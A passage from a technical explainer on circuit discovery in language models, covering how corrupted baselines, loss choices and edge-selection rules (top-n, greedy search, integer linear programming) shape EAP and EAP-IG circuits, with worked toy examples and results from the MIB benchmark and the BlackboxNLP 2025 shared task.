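
The corrupted input, or baseline, affects the EAP-IG score in two ways. It supplies z′(u), one term of the difference that multiplies the gradient. It is also the start of the path, so it determines where EAP-IG computes the gradients. In plain EAP, it affects only the difference, because the single gradient comes from the clean prompt.

Suppose an edge carries a number x, the metric is x², and x is 3 on the clean prompt, where the slope is 6. With a baseline of 0, EAP predicts a change of −3 × 6 = −18, and with a baseline of 2 it predicts −1 × 6 = −6. The score shrinks to a third because the difference between the baseline and the clean value does. EAP-IG with many steps gives −3 × 3 = −9 for the first baseline and −1 × 5 = −5 for the second. Its score shrinks less because a path that starts at 2 skips the part of the curve where the slope is smallest, which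 raises the average slope from 3 to 5.

### Edges with the same activation in both runs

If an edge carries the same activation on both prompts, z′(u) − z(u) is zero, so the score is zero whatever the gradient, the path or the number of steps. Exact patching also gives zero, because it replaces the activation with an identical one, so the zero score is not an approximation error.

Integrated gradients behaves the same way on images. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero even if it belongs to the object that the classifier recognised. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee discussed this effect in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). It is a flaw for images because nobody meant to exclude black pixels, but circuit researchers use it deliberately to exclude whatever the two prompts have in common.

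On IOI, the choice of corruption determines how much the clean and corrupted prompts share. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma. Hanna and colleagues change only the tenth, the second "John", to a third name such as "Sally". GPT-2's activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the activations at the first nine positions are identical in both runs, and only the last five positions can contribute to a score.

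*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* uses a corruption that replaces all three names with unrelated ones, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a bottle to". The clean and corrupted runs then have the same activations only at "When", so the other 13 positions can all contribute.

In a graph with separate edges for each position, the third-name corruption therefore gives a score of zero to every edge within the first nine positions. In the usual graph, which adds up the scores across positions, few edges score exactly zero, because an edge with no difference early in the sentence can still have one later. The direct edge from the embedding to the logits does score exactly zero under both corruptions, because the logits depend on the last position, where the clean and corrupted prompts both have the token "to".

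When only the third name is corrupted, edges out of the embedding can carry only the change from "John" to "Sally", so the circuit covers how the model notices a repeated name and uses it to choose between Mary and John. When all the names change, these edges also carry the identities of the first two names, for example into the value inputs of the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. Edges that pick up the names can then enter the circuit too.

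The third-name corruption also hides part of how the model detects repetition. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes heads that copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, where later heads find it when the name is repeated. The copying heads have the same output at that token in both runs, so their edges score zero there. If these edges appear in a third-name circuit, their scores must come from other positions.

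Mueller and colleagues provide eight corrupted versions of each IOI prompt. The table shows the running example under four of these corruptions and under the one that uses three unrelated names.

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a bottle to | none | whether a name occurs twice |
| When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a bottle to | none | whether a name occurs twice, and all the names |
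| When Gary and Nora went to the store, Nora gave a bottle to | Gary | the names, but not the pattern |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a bottle to | John | which name occurs twice |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to | Mary | the order of the first two names |

Papers label these corruptions inconsistently. Mueller and colleagues call the third-name version "ABC", while *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* uses the same label for prompts with three unrelated names.

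The last corruption in the table leaves the right answer unchanged, so the logit difference should be about the same on both prompts. This corruption can help find edges that carry word order, but the denominator of normalised faithfulness would be close to zero.

Multiple-choice questions raise the same issue. One prompt in Mueller and colleagues' dataset states that salmon meat is pink and asks for its colour, with "pink" as option D. Replacing the letters A to D with the numbers 1 to 4 changes the answer to "4" but leaves "pink" in fourth place. An edge that carries only the position of the right option would have nearly the same activation on both prompts, so it would score close to zero even though the model needs it to answer. Moving "pink" to third place would change that edge's activation substantially.

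Mueller and colleagues conclude that the corrupted input largely defines the task. Two circuits found with different corruptions can therefore both be right, because they account for different parts of the model's behaviour.

### Counterfactual, mean, zero and learned baselines

A matched corrupted prompt is called a counterfactual baseline. Researchers also use three baselines that stay the same for every prompt. A mean baseline is a node's average output over many prompts, and a zero baseline is a vector of zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the optimal baseline, a constant vector trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible when it replaces the node's output.

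Suppose three edges each carry one number, and the loss has a slope of −1 with respect to each. The first number represents whether "John" occurs twice, and is 4 on the clean prompt, 1 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on average. The second represents the location mentioned in the sentence (the store), and is 6 on both prompts but 2 on average. The third is a constant 5 that the model needs in every sentence. These values give the following EAP scores.

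| What the edge carries | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether "John" occurs twice | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The place | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The counterfactual baseline selects only the edge that matters to the task. The mean baseline ranks the edge carrying the place above it, and the zero baseline ranks both other edges above it. The example gives all edges the same gradient to isolate the effect of the baseline. In a real model, the edge carrying the place would probably have a small gradient on IOI, which would lower its score.

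*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes the same distinction for testing circuits. Counterfactual and mean baselines remove information that varies between prompts but keep what is constant, such as general grammar processing. An edge with a constant activation can therefore be essential when researchers set the rest of the model to zero, but unnecessary when they replace the rest with corrupted activations. A learned baseline is the same for every prompt, so it also removes everything that varies between them, including the place a prompt mentions. How much a mean baseline removes depends on which prompts are averaged. If they all mention a store, the average keeps that information.

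Baselines can also contain activations that the model never produces. A head may never output a vector of zeros, and Hanna and colleagues cite earlier advice that zeroing even unimportant nodes can break a model. Averages can be unrealistic too. If an edge carries 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never has. A vector trained to lower the model's loss need not resemble a real activation either. A corrupted prompt always supplies activations that the model does produce, but patching them into a clean run can still create combinations that no prompt would.

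A path that starts at zero has a further problem in GPT-2, which normalises the vector entering each head. Shrinking the whole input vector to 20% of its size therefore gives the first layer's heads almost exactly the same input as before, so blends along such a path would hardly test how these heads respond to a different input.

### EAP with three baselines

Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with counterfactual, mean and learned baselines, but not a zero baseline, and kept the rest of the scoring method fixed. For the learned baseline, they trained a vector for each component in advance, starting from the component's mean output. This is simpler than Li and Janson's original procedure, which learns the vectors and the circuit together, but it was still too slow for the larger models.

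The table gives their results on the public test set. Besides IOI and multiple choice, the tasks are arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has school science questions split into an easy and a hard set. Lower is better for CMD, and higher is better for CPR.

| Model and task | CMD, counterfactual | CMD, mean | CMD, learned | CPR, counterfactual | CPR, mean | CPR, learned |
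|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.06 | 0.25 | – | 1.29 | 0.68 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 0.01 | 0.04 | – | 0.85 | 0.98 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.07 | – | 0.55 | 0.35 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
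| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 0.08 | 0.20 | – | 1.49 | 0.33 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.16 | – | 1.00 | 0.13 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC easy | 0.04 | 0.22 | – | 1.08 | 0.26 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC easy | 0.11 | 0.28 | – | 0.80 | 0.34 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC hard | 0.18 | 0.20 | – | 0.82 | 0.80 | – |

The counterfactual baseline has the lowest CMD in every row and the highest CPR in all but two. On a separate private test set, another baseline had a lower CMD in two cases. For Llama on the easy ARC questions, the mean baseline scored 0.19 and the counterfactual baseline 0.20. For Qwen on multiple choice, the learned baseline scored 0.11 and the counterfactual baseline 0.12.

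Both exceptions on CPR are on IOI. For Qwen, the counterfactual baseline scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.28 that Mueller and colleagues measured for random scores. The single gradient on the clean prompt is a more likely cause than the corrupted prompts, because EAP-IG reached 1.63 with the same prompts.

The mean and learned baselines have similar CMD, which makes sense for two constants that remove the same kinds of information. Their CPR can differ widely, although Mueller and colleagues say that the two baselines perform similarly. For GPT-2 small on IOI, CPR is 0.95 with the learned baseline and 0.29 with the mean baseline.

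These results favour the counterfactual baseline partly because the benchmark tests every circuit by replacing the edges outside it with corrupted activations. This gives an advantage to circuits found with the same activations, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison would also test each circuit with mean and learned replacements. Li and Janson compared circuits on Greater-Than under several kinds of replacement, but they changed the replacement in both the search and the test, so their comparison does not isolate the replacement's effect on the scores.

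One of the benchmark's tests avoids this advantage. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to perform IOI with a known circuit, then measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. EAP's AUC was 0.78 with the mean baseline, 0.77 with the learned one and 0.73 with the counterfactual one. This reverses the order, but the differences are small and come from a single six-layer model. Exact patching scored 0.28 on that model, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, so the test may not be a reliable guide to other models.

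### Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs

Researchers can also swap the roles of the two prompts and estimate the effect of restoring one clean activation in the corrupted run, as Nanda's original version did. They call this direction denoising and the usual one noising. The reversed EAP score is

reversed score of (u, v) = (z(u) − z′(u)) · ∇L(x′)

where x′ is v's input on the corrupted prompt. The difference only changes sign, which does not affect a ranking by absolute value. Any change in the ranking must therefore come from the gradient, which the program now takes at the other end of the path.

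For EAP-IG, swapping the clean and corrupted prompts hardly matters if the loss stays the same. The path is the same line in the opposite direction, so with many steps the average gradient is the same. With five steps, the scores differ only because the average includes one end of the path and not the other. The mean of the clean and corrupted gradients does not change. But with the KL divergence, a swap usually changes the loss too, because the reference becomes the output on the corrupted prompt.

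*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of logic gate to explain which edges each direction finds. An AND gate needs both inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The earlier network with metric ab is an AND gate, and the one with metric a + b − ab is an OR gate. If a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, EAP gives each edge a score of the following size.

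| Gate | Metric | Gradient on the clean prompt | Gradient on the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 1 | 0 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | a + b | 1 | 1 |

EAP therefore misses both edges of an OR gate in the usual direction and both edges of an AND gate in the reverse direction. ACDC keeps one edge of an OR gate, because that edge becomes necessary once ACDC has removed the other.

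Chen and colleagues find one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They classify an edge as AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. The two circuits need to have about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit left out only because it was smaller, and the method would mislabel them as AND.

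The AND, OR and ADDER labels were tested on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, while for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. In circuits found with ACDC, the edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected if those heads back each other up.

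Chen and colleagues then compared circuits with equal numbers of edges on IOI, Greater-Than and an agreement task in which the model completes "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". Deleting a combined circuit from the model hurt performance more than deleting a noising circuit, especially for EAP, so the combined circuit contains more of what the model can use to do the task. Combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful, and both were more faithful than denoising circuits. The second direction therefore adds little for researchers who need only a faithful circuit, but it is useful for disabling a behaviour, which requires knowing about the backups. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies how to locate mechanisms in models that undergo further training, also combines both directions to recover complete gates.

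The direction of patching also matters when testing a circuit. The usual test runs the clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit. A researcher can instead run the corrupted prompt and restore clean activations inside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that this lets clean information reach the output through edges outside the circuit. A circuit with missing edges could therefore pass this test and fail the usual one.

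### Blends that match no text

Only the ends of the path correspond to real prompts, whichever direction it runs. GPT-2 has one embedding for each token in its vocabulary, and a mixture of 60% "John" and 40% "Sally" is not one of them. Hanna and colleagues note that such mixtures cannot be written as text.

The corruption determines how unusual the blends of clean and corrupted inputs are. Each replaced name adds a blended vector at its position, so replacing all three names creates three. If the corrupted prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", the halfway blend partly matches both earlier names. A head that detects repeated names would then have two partial matches, which does not happen with real text.

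This seemed to do little harm on Hanna and colleagues' tasks, where EAP-IG did at least as well as averaging the clean and corrupted gradients. But the two methods might differ more when the corruption changes many tokens.

### Doing without a corrupted prompt

*Beyond Patching* avoids corrupted prompts because the circuit depends on them. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, averaging over several paraphrases of each prompt to reduce the influence of wording. For the heads or MLPs of each layer, it then uses singular value decomposition to find a few directions that account for most of the gradients, and scores each component by how much it contributes to them.

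On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or exceeded EAP and its variants. In the comparison with the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, its ten highest-scoring components were all correct. But it scores heads and MLP weight matrices, so it cannot show which connections between them matter. It also still needs some contrasts, since the loss may compare a right answer with a wrong one, and the evaluation replaces the selected components' activations with corrupted ones.

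### Three losses, three rankings

The loss affects the ranking through its gradient with respect to the logits, which is the first step of the backward pass. When the loss is the negative logit difference on IOI, this gradient is always −1 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for every other token. The gradients of the probability difference and the KL divergence depend on the model's current probabilities.

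Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Mary", "John" and "the". The model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the clean prompt, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on one of the blends. Three edges lead directly to the logits, and corrupting each changes one logit by 1. The difference times the gradient on that blend is as follows.

| Effect of corrupting the edge | Logit difference | Probability difference | KL divergence |
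|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers "Mary" | 1 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Raises "John" | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Raises "the" | 0 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The third edge scores zero under the logit difference. Under the KL divergence, it ranks level with the first, and the second scores zero because the probability of "John" on this blend already matches the clean one. Raising the logit of "the" by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the logits of both names by 1, so the third edge could be part of how the model recognises that a name should come next. Whether such an edge enters the circuit also depends on the corruption. A name should come next in both the clean prompt and the third-name prompt, so the edge's activation might barely differ between them, which would keep its score near zero whatever the loss.

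The probability difference can also saturate. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.98 on the clean prompt and the other two tokens have 0.01 each, the slope for "Mary" is only 0.03 in size, compared with 0.32 in the table. Prompts on which the model is confident then contribute little to an average over many prompts. The logit difference weights all prompts equally in this first step. Hanna and colleagues considered extending it to tasks with many right answers by comparing the mean logit of the right answers with that of the wrong ones, but found this not entirely satisfying. In the Greater-Than example there are 58 right years, so raising the logit of any one of them by 1 raises the mean by 0.017, whether the model gives that year a high probability or almost none.

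The KL divergence avoids this difficulty, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task. Chen and colleagues mention the objection that it gives too much weight to irrelevant words, so they also report accuracy.

Hanna and colleagues ran both EAP-IG and exact patching with the KL divergence as an alternative loss. They did not use it with EAP because the gradient would be zero. On IOI, exact patching clearly beat the gradient methods only when the loss was the logit difference. On subject–verb agreement, EAP-IG selected fewer disconnected edges with the KL divergence, where pruning left 970 of 1,000 edges, than with the probability difference, where it left 916. For each task, they later used the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, which came from either exact patching or EAP-IG with the KL divergence.

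The largest gain was on Hypernymy, where EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, about 6% of the graph. At that size, EAP's circuit was only halfway to full faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues caution that the circuit may lack attention heads that lower performance.

A circuit can get a perfect normalised faithfulness score while missing edges that affect the model's output. On Hypernymy, GPT-2 small has a probability difference of 0.21 on clean prompts and −0.07 on corrupted ones, so a fully faithful circuit has to raise it by 0.28. Suppose that some of the full model's edges raise it by 0.38 and others lower it by 0.10. A circuit with helpful edges that raise it by 0.28 and no harmful edges would have a faithfulness of 1, even though it lacks some of the helpful edges and all of the harmful ones. Measuring the KL divergence between the circuit's output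 and the model's would be a stricter test, because a circuit with the wrong mixture of edges could match the probability difference and still give individual words the wrong probabilities.

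## Turning edge scores into a circuit

To turn edge scores into a circuit, researchers have to choose which edges to keep, and two reasonable rules can produce different circuits from the same scores.

### Top-n selection and orphan nodes

The simplest rule is to sort the edges by absolute score and keep the n highest. Syed and colleagues select edges this way, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies the same rule to connections between single neurons.

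This rule does not guarantee that the chosen edges connect. If a node has no incoming edges in the circuit, all its inputs are corrupted, so it outputs what it would on the corrupted prompt. If a node has no outgoing edges, nothing it computes can reach the logits. Hanna and colleagues therefore remove both kinds of orphan node along with their edges. Removing one orphan can create another, so they repeat the step until none are left. This pruning does not change the circuit's output, but it shows how many of the n chosen edges had no effect on it.

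A graph with five nodes shows how this happens. It contains the embedding, three components A, B and C, and the logits, with these invented scores:

| | into A | into B | into C | into logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from embedding | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| from A | | 8 | −4 | 3 |
| from B | | | 1 | 2 |
| from C | | | | 7 |

With n = 4, top-n selection keeps embedding → A (9), A → B (8), C → logits (7) and embedding → C (5). Pruning removes A → B because B has no outgoing edge, then removes embedding → A because A no longer has one. This discards the two highest-scoring edges in the graph and leaves only embedding → C → logits. With n = 3, pruning removes every edge, as it did to EAP's small circuits on subject–verb agreement.

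In a real model, a node can easily have one strong incoming edge and hundreds of weak outgoing ones, because every later node reads its output. Top-n selection may then keep the strong edge but drop all the weak ones that make it useful.

### Greedy search from the logits

Hanna and colleagues avoid half of this problem with a greedy search:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
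2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

In the example, the search first takes C → logits (7), which adds C to the circuit. Edges into C are now available, and the search takes the best available edge, embedding → C (5). It then takes A → C, whose absolute score of 4 is higher than the 3 of A → logits. This adds A, so the search can take embedding → A (9). The table compares the two rules after pruning.

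| n | Top-n selection | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | nothing | embedding → C, C → logits |
| 4 | embedding → C, C → logits | embedding → C, C → logits, A → C, embedding → A |
| 5 | embedding → C, C → logits, A → C, embedding → A | the same four edges and A → logits |

Every node that the greedy search adds already has a route to the logits, but it may have no input. At n = 3, the search stops after adding A → C, before it can add an edge into A, so pruning removes A → C. Hanna and colleagues note that running the search forwards from the embedding would instead guarantee that every added node has an input. In the example, a forward search with three edges would add embedding → A, A → B and embedding → C, none of which reaches the logits.

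The search also does not look ahead, so it can add high-scoring edges late. A → B has the second-highest score in the graph, but the search adds it seventh because it cannot consider the edge until B is in the circuit, and B's outgoing edges score only 2 and 1.

Hanna and colleagues report that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than top-n selection. But greedy search did not fix EAP's problems on subject–verb agreement, where both methods produced circuits with many heads that had no inputs.

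### How many edges to keep

Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance. Changing the target can reverse which of two models has the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares two copies of GPT-2 small, one trained further in the ordinary way and the other with adversarial training, which makes small changes to the embeddings chosen to raise the model's error. The table shows how many edges each copy needed on IOI when the edges with the highest absolute EAP-IG scores were kept.

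| Faithfulness | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 512 | 1,000 |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a target of 0.70, ordinary training seems to give the smaller circuit. At 0.95, its circuit is eight times as large as the other and contains about half of the graph. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so smaller circuits might also reach these targets, and the two circuits that tie at 0.85 may differ in size.

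Instead of defending one cut-off, a researcher can try several and see which edges survive. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this for graphs of learned features and gives each edge a stability score:

stability of e = (number of settings in which e survives) / (number of settings tried)

For the greedy circuits above, with n = 3, 4 and 5 as the settings, C → logits has a stability of 1, A → C has 2/3 and A → logits has 1/3. The score covers only the settings tried, so an edge that is kept at every cut-off could still disappear with a different corrupted prompt.

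### Signed and absolute scores

The greedy circuit with four edges includes A → C, whose score of −4 means corrupting it should improve the model's performance. If the search ranked edges by signed score, it would choose A → logits (3) at that step. The signed circuit should perform better on the task, while the absolute circuit keeps a part of the model that pushes it away from the correct answer.

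Hanna and colleagues accepted the lower performance because they wanted complete circuits, with no important component missing. They argue that many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. They had no practical test of completeness, so they could not show that their circuits were complete.

The MIB benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). Zhang and Wang describe the official evaluation the same way. A method's CPR and CMD therefore evaluate two different series of circuits built from the same scores, so a high CPR and a low CMD do not imply that any single circuit both performs well and resembles the model.

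Under signed ranking, the helpful edges enter first and the harmful ones last, so faithfulness can rise far above 1 and fall back only as the circuit approaches the full model. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 5.62 with greedy selection, which means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits had more than five times the full model's normalised performance. Under absolute ranking, a small circuit that happens to contain mostly harmful edges can do worse than the fully corrupted model.

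### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on the MIB benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. For each model and task, a team could upload either edge scores, in which case the organisers built circuits from the highest-scoring edges, or nine finished circuits containing 0.1% to 50% of the edges. The organisers evaluated the entries on a private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects absent from the public training and test data.

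Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how they chose edges. Their first change deals with unstable signs. When they computed the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges on IOI in GPT-2 small had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figure was 6.5%. They filter such edges with bootstrapping, which draws new datasets from the original one with replacement and scores the edges on each. With τ datasets, the interval for an edge is

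mean score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the scores) / √τ

The filter keeps an edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a significance threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero and an edge's score has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over ten datasets. The interval runs from −0.011 to 0.051, which includes zero, so the filter drops the edge.

The filter is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation across bootstrapped datasets already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so dividing it by √τ makes the interval too narrow. With 100 bootstrapped datasets instead of ten, the interval in the example would run from 0.010 to 0.030 and the edge would pass, even without any new data.

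The second change, for circuits ranked by absolute score, is a positive-negative ratio that reserves part of the edge budget for positive scores, so that harmful edges don't crowd out helpful ones. With a ratio of 0.6 and a budget of ten edges, the program first takes the six edges with the highest positive scores, then the four remaining edges with the highest absolute scores.

The third change replaces greedy search with integer linear programming (ILP), which looks for the best set of edges as a whole:

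maximise Σ a(e) · x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ k

Here a(e) is the score of edge e, x(e) is 1 if the circuit includes e and 0 otherwise, and k is the budget. Further constraints require every chosen node except the embedding to have an incoming edge, and every chosen node except the logits to have an outgoing one. Because edges only run forwards, these constraints ensure that every chosen edge lies on a path from the embedding to the logits, so no pruning is needed.

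In the five-node example with k = 5, greedy search selects edges with absolute scores of 7, 5, 4, 9 and 3, for a total of 28. Integer linear programming (ILP) would reach 31 by including the weak edge B → logits (2), which connects A → B (8) to the logits.

The table shows results on the public test set. For each measure, Nikankin and colleagues used the combination of changes that did best across the validation data. Lower is better for CMD, and higher is better for CPR.

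| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, ILP and ratio | CPR, greedy | CPR, ILP and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
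| Gemma-2-2B, ARC easy | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Both combinations beat greedy search in four of six settings, mostly by very little. The largest improvement in CMD is 0.0026, while the largest loss is 0.0102. The only substantial gain in CPR, 0.24 on IOI in Qwen, is smaller than the difference between two measurements of what should be the same baseline. Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 2.49 for EAP-IG with greedy search on IOI in GPT-2 small, while the benchmark's value for EAP-IG is 1.85.

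The validation results suggest that most of the improvement in CPR came from bootstrapping. On its own, bootstrapping raised CPR in all six settings, whereas ILP alone raised it in two. But bootstrapping alone worsened CMD on IOI in Qwen from 0.025 to 0.285, perhaps because the largest circuits need some of the edges that the filter removes. The ratio alone lowered CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small from 0.041 to 0.022 but worsened it in three other settings.

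ILP found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but they were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate edge scores and expect ILP to help more as scores improve. That may be too hopeful, because ILP maximises a sum of single-edge scores, which leaves out interactions between edges even when the scores are exact. ILP also becomes slow on large graphs. The best ratio differs between models and tasks.

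### Combining scores from several methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined scores from different methods without changing the selection rule. Their parallel ensemble gives each edge the mean of its scores from EAP, EAP-IG with blended inputs and EAP-IG with blended activations. They also tried weighted averages, maxima and minima, but the plain mean worked best.

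Mondorf and colleagues' sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Edge pruning gives every edge a mask value between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (clean), then adjusts the values by gradient descent so that the circuit behaves like the model while using few edges. Mondorf and colleagues rank the absolute EAP-IG scores within each layer, convert the ranks into initial probabilities of keeping each edge, and train for 1,000 steps. The learned values have no sign, so the program takes the signs either from EAP-IG or from the gradient of the metric with respect to the mask.

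The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores with equal weight, but edge pruning can have more influence than this suggests. Suppose one edge scores 0.2 with each EAP method and 1 with edge pruning, and another scores 0.3 with each EAP method and 0 with edge pruning. The means are 0.40 and 0.225, so the first edge ranks higher even though all three EAP methods score the second higher.

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), from the remaining team, scores entire paths from the embedding to the logits. To score a path, it changes only the signal that travels along that path, and it extends a path backwards only if the path's effect so far exceeds a threshold. A set of complete paths has no orphan nodes. The benchmark required edge scores, so the team scored each edge by adding up the scores of all the paths that use it.

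### Results on the private test set

The table compares CPR on the three settings that all the teams entered. The edge-selection entry here combines bootstrapping, the ratio and ILP.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG with blended inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
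| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble raised average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, mainly because of a gain on IOI in GPT-2 small. Its average CMD matched the baseline's, at 0.03. The parallel ensemble gained on IOI but lost as much on multiple choice, so its average did not change. Scoring whole paths worked well in GPT-2 small but failed in Qwen. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges for a deeper model.

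The private baseline in the first row comes from Mondorf and colleagues. Arad and colleagues instead list 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 for EAP-IG in their table of private results. Mondorf and colleagues report exactly these values for the public test set, so Arad and colleagues seem to have compared private results with public baselines. Edge selection appears to improve CPR on IOI in both models when compared with these lower public baselines, but it improves none of the three scores when compared with the private baseline.

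The organisers found no clear winner. They considered the edge-selection entry especially strong on CMD and the hybrid ensemble strongest on CPR. Most differences from EAP-IG on CMD were only about 0.01, though, and on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B the edge-selection entry scored 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times, which could differ greatly because edge pruning trains for 1,000 steps, while EAP-IG typically needs five gradients for each prompt pair.

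### Using EAP as a filter

In the sequential ensemble, edge pruning can restore an edge that EAP-IG ranked low. Other pipelines use EAP as a filter and run the slower method only on the edges that pass.

Syed and colleagues combined the two methods on Docstring, using EAP to prune edges and ACDC to test those that remained. In GPT-2 small, for example, keeping 5% of the edges would leave ACDC about 1,600 to test instead of 32,491. The combination's better match with the published circuit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Syed and colleagues varied the EAP and ACDC thresholds independently and chose neither in advance, which gave them more chances of a good match than one threshold would. They also measured agreement with the published circuit rather than faithfulness.

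*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses edge pruning as the second stage. Its method, HAP, first applies EAP with a very low threshold so that weakly scored edges can pass, then trains masks for the remaining edges. The paper compares HAP with EAP alone and edge pruning alone on IOI in GPT-2 small. Each circuit keeps about 6% of the edges.

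| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

HAP took 46% less time than edge pruning and was almost as faithful. It still took about 400 times as long as EAP, whose circuit reached 90% of the edge-pruning circuit's logit difference. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what EAP leaves out. Gu and colleagues found that EAP alone missed some of the four heads that stop the model from copying the repeated name, while HAP kept them all. These heads work together with others, so their individual scores are low.

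Even with a low threshold, the filter discards backup edges that EAP scores at zero, so they never reach the edge pruning step. EAP-IG might be a safer filter for such edges, but Gu and colleagues tested only EAP, on one task in one model, and did not tune the threshold.

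## Benchmark results and repeatability

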